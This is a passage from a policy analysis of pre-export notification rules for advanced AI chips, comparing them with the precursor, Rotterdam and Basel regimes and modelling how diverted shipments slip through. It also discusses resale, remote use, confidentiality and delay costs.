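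The data centre could also sell the ten servers secretly, and no notice would reveal it. An inspector might later find ten machines missing, or ten dummies with copied labels like those in the Super Micro case. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to test that the equipment works, examine the labels for tampering and verify the identity of the people showing them around. (One of the Super Micro defendants allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.)

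### Three rules for unanswered notices

The official in the example answered in time. When an official doesn't answer, the governments could treat silence as consent, as they usually do for precursors, or borrow one of two rules from other trades.

The Rotterdam Convention covers hazardous chemicals such as certain pesticides. A country that has banned or severely restricted a chemical at home must notify the importing country before exporting it, and the importing country must acknowledge receipt within 30 days. If it doesn't, the exporting country must send a second notice and make reasonable efforts to make sure it arrives. The shipment does not have to wait for the acknowledgement. According to FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, the notice is for information and requires no decision. It is due only before the first export of each calendar year.

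The Basel Convention on hazardous waste is much stricter. The exporting country has to notify the importing country in writing and may not let the waste leave until it has written consent and confirmation of a contract for safe disposal. The importing government can agree, refuse, set conditions or ask for more information. Whoever disposes of the waste must later confirm that it has arrived and that disposal is complete.

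The best figures for these rules measure slightly different things. The figures for written consent come from an EU rule on hazardous chemicals. That rule resembles the Basel procedure for waste, but the rate for waste could be higher or lower.

| Rule | If nobody answers | How often authorities respond |
|---|---|---|
| Silence as consent | The shipment may leave | Viewed 85% of PEN Online notices, 2006 to July 2025 |
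| Acknowledgement within 30 days | The exporting country sends a second notice | Acknowledged 69% of EU notices, 2020–2022 |
| Written consent | The shipment stays | Answered 58% of EU requests for consent to chemical exports, 2020–2022 |

The 69 per cent comes from European Commission data on 28,423 notices, of which importing countries acknowledged 19,633. The EU resent the other 8,790, so the figure seems to count only answers to the first notice. The rate was 67 per cent in 2017–2019. The EU also notifies countries outside the convention, which have no treaty duty to acknowledge notices, so the rate among members may be somewhat higher. The Commission says contact details in importing countries change frequently, which would explain some of the missing acknowledgements.

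The European Commission's *Summary of the Synthesis Report* (2025) records that EU countries handled 7,233 requests for consent in three years. About 3,000 of them got no answer. The response rate had been 54 per cent in the previous period, when the EU sent 3,363 first reminders for 5,058 requests. This suggests that importing countries answered only about a third of those requests within 30 days. A consent normally lasts for up to three calendar years, and officials might answer even less often if they had to approve every shipment.

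So many unanswered requests would paralyse trade if every export had to wait for a reply. After 60 days without one, an EU country can waive the need for consent for up to 12 months if certain conditions are met. Exporters' requests for waivers rose from 571 in 2017–2019 to 1,328 in 2020–2022, faster than requests for consent. When waivers are used often, a strict consent rule can work almost like a rule that treats silence as consent, except that the exporting authority still has to decide whether to grant the waiver.

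That exception is valuable for chips. A sensible compromise would require written consent for a buyer's first large order and for every order from a reseller without a named end user. An established data centre could receive further shipments if its government had acknowledged the notice and not objected. If the importing authority hadn't answered after 60 days, the exporting authority could release the goods, but only after doing its own check on the buyer and recording its reasons.

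### How a bad shipment can get through

Even a well-designed system stops a bad shipment only if several people do their jobs in turn. The rates below illustrate this and are not estimates for chips. The 85 per cent is INCB's figure for the share of precursor notices that are viewed, and the other three rates are assumptions.

| Step | Assumed rate | Bad shipments left in the chain, out of 100 | Stopped if this step never failed |
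|---|---|---|---|
| The exporting government sends a notice | 90% | 90 | 34 |
| The importing authority views it | 85% | 77 | 36 |
| An official recognises the problem | 50% | 38 | 61 |
| The objection arrives in time to stop the goods | 80% | 31 | 38 |

Multiplying the four rates gives 30.6 per cent, so the system stops only about 31 of every 100 bad shipments, even though no single step looks disastrous. Halving any one of the rates would halve the result.

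Spotting false buyers is the weakest step and has the most room for improvement. If every authority read every notice but officials were no better at spotting false buyers, the system would stop only five more shipments in every 100. If officials spotted every false buyer, the number of shipments stopped would double. With these numbers, money for investigators, company records and access to electricity data would do more good than a better website.

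Smugglers can also send their orders to the countries where officials view the fewest notices. If officials there viewed only 40 per cent, the share of their orders stopped would fall to about 14 per cent. This drop would not be visible in a viewing rate averaged across countries.

In the same illustration, the number of bad shipments held depends heavily on the rule for unanswered notices. If shipments could not leave until somebody had opened the notice, the 13 or 14 bad shipments whose notices nobody viewed would also be held, raising the total from 31 to 44. If shipments needed written consent, late objections would no longer matter, and the total would be 52. The other 48 would be 10 for which nobody sent a notice and 38 that officials approved by mistake.

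This improvement would also delay lawful buyers. At the same viewing rate, 15 per cent of honest orders would be held until somebody opened the notice. If officials answered as rarely as they answer the EU's requests about hazardous chemicals, the share would be 42 per cent. The stricter rule therefore needs a waiver, and it makes more sense for new buyers than for well-known ones.

### Importing governments that want the chips

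The precursor system relies on governments' shared interest in keeping the chemicals from traffickers. Kenya's government gains nothing if a local trafficker gets 500 kilograms of pseudoephedrine. But many governments want AI chips for the investment, jobs and computing power they bring. An official who suspects that a local data centre has Chinese customers may therefore welcome the business and not object.

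This is probably the most important difference between the two trades. In the illustration, if officials recognised or admitted a problem in 10 per cent of bad shipments instead of 50, the system would stop only about 6 in 100 of them.

The exporting government should therefore keep its own veto, so that either government could stop a shipment. BIS would treat the importing government's acceptance as evidence about the buyer, to weigh against its own intelligence and that government's record. If BIS's checks caught a fifth of the notified shipments that the importing government failed to stop, the total in the illustration would rise from 31 to about 42 in 100.

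A veto can't replace an honest answer from the importing government, because local officials are the ones who can visit the building. But that government's interests only partly conflict with Washington's. A country that becomes known for smuggling may find it harder to buy chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that many chip users in countries under suspicion would like to be able to prove that they comply with export conditions. Faster approval for countries whose checks prove reliable would give their governments another reason to check carefully.

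Some governments may be afraid to object. Chinese officials have repeatedly threatened countries that considered following the US controls, according to Allen and Goldston. Similarly, in arms control, governments tend not to request a challenge inspection if the suspected violator has a powerful protector, according to Uppsala University. The university proposes that unusual data trigger an inspection without any government having to accuse another. The chip secretariat could likewise hold a shipment automatically if the chips ordered needed more power than the building had, or if the same serial numbers appeared in two countries.

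Governments could also misuse objections, for instance to delay chips for a foreign company that competes with a local one. A government that objects should therefore have to give a reason that the exporting authority can check. If the authority found the reason baseless, it could release the chips, although the importing government could still refuse them entry.

### Chips that are resold or used remotely

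An illegal laboratory uses up a precursor, but a chip can work for years and change hands several times. A pre-export notice describes only the first buyer's plans. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* makes a broader version of this criticism, arguing that export controls depend on being able to verify what happens after the sale but provide no way to do so.

Resale is hard for the United States to police alone. US law still applies to the chips after export, and a foreign reseller who breaks it can face penalties. But Nvidia and the server makers are generally not responsible for what a reseller does unless they knew, or avoided finding out, that it would divert the chips. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that tracking chips through foreign companies may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments, since investigators would need access to the companies' records and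 perhaps their buildings. Requiring owners to give notice of re-exports would provide some of that cooperation, at least for owners who obey the law.

For owners who don't, the governments would need checks after delivery. Avellar and Grunewald suggest location checks based on reply times, and asking owners at short notice to send back randomly chosen chips. An owner who has sold those chips to a smuggler cannot comply. Location checks work poorly while chips are in transit or in storage, the period that advance notice covers.

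Remote use is a harder problem because the chips can stay at their declared location, so notices and inspections would show nothing wrong. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains that, for advanced chips sold to China under licence, BIS already requires the exporter to confirm that no banned user will get access, even remotely or after the sale. A notice could ask whether the buyer plans to rent out computing power. The answers would identify the data centres whose customer records need checking later, though the notification system could not do that checking.

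### Trade secrets and delays

An order for 20,000 AI chips can show a competitor how large a model the buyer intends to train, and roughly when, whereas an order for pseudoephedrine shows little more than that the buyer makes cold medicine. The importing government may own or subsidise a rival, so companies have good reason to worry about who reads the notice.

The precursor treaty lets the sending government require confidentiality, and a chip agreement would need at least the same protection. It could also limit what officials receive. To check a buyer, they need its name, its address and the size of the order, but not the price or the contract. The secretariat could hold the serial numbers and release them to inspectors when needed. A few orders, such as those for an allied military, might have to be exempt. Smugglers could exploit these exemptions, so the exporting government should have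 to approve each one.

The cost of delay is easier to estimate. If chips lose a fifth of their value in a year, a three-week delay costs about 1.2 per cent, or roughly $180,000 to $240,000 for the 512-chip order. That is a real burden for a small data centre. But buyers often order chips months ahead, and the manufacturer can send the notice while it is still building the servers. Most honest buyers would then lose no time unless an official had questions.

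Mistakes in the forms would cause some delays too. In 2020–2022, EU countries accepted 32,270 notices about hazardous chemicals and asked exporters to correct and resubmit 3,010. Missing importer details were a recurring problem. The number of corrections had fallen by almost half since the previous period, perhaps because companies had learned what the form required.

### Few manufacturers and many resellers

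In some respects chips are easier to control than precursors. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), so governments could register chips as they leave the factory. Acetic anhydride has many producers. Each chip can also have a serial number that stays with it when it is resold, while one drum of acetic anhydride is much like another.

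Traffickers can also switch to a chemical that no government has listed yet, while chip smugglers cannot easily switch to an unlisted substitute. A buyer could use more of the slower chips that fall below the threshold, but this would take more power and equipment to do the same work. The governments would still have to review the threshold as chips improve.

Once chips leave the factory, many companies sell them. Avellar and Grunewald name three major distributors (TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics), which mostly sell through many smaller resellers around the world. CNAS (2024) reports that anyone can set up a shell company online within hours or days for a few thousand dollars, whereas adding a company to the US restricted list can take years. A pre-export notice gives the importing government a chance to examine a company that is not on any restricted list.

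Customers usually want repairs and technical support, so manufacturers could check the serial number in each request against the register and report any chip that turned up in the wrong country. Smugglers' customers might go without support, but the chips would then be worth less to them.
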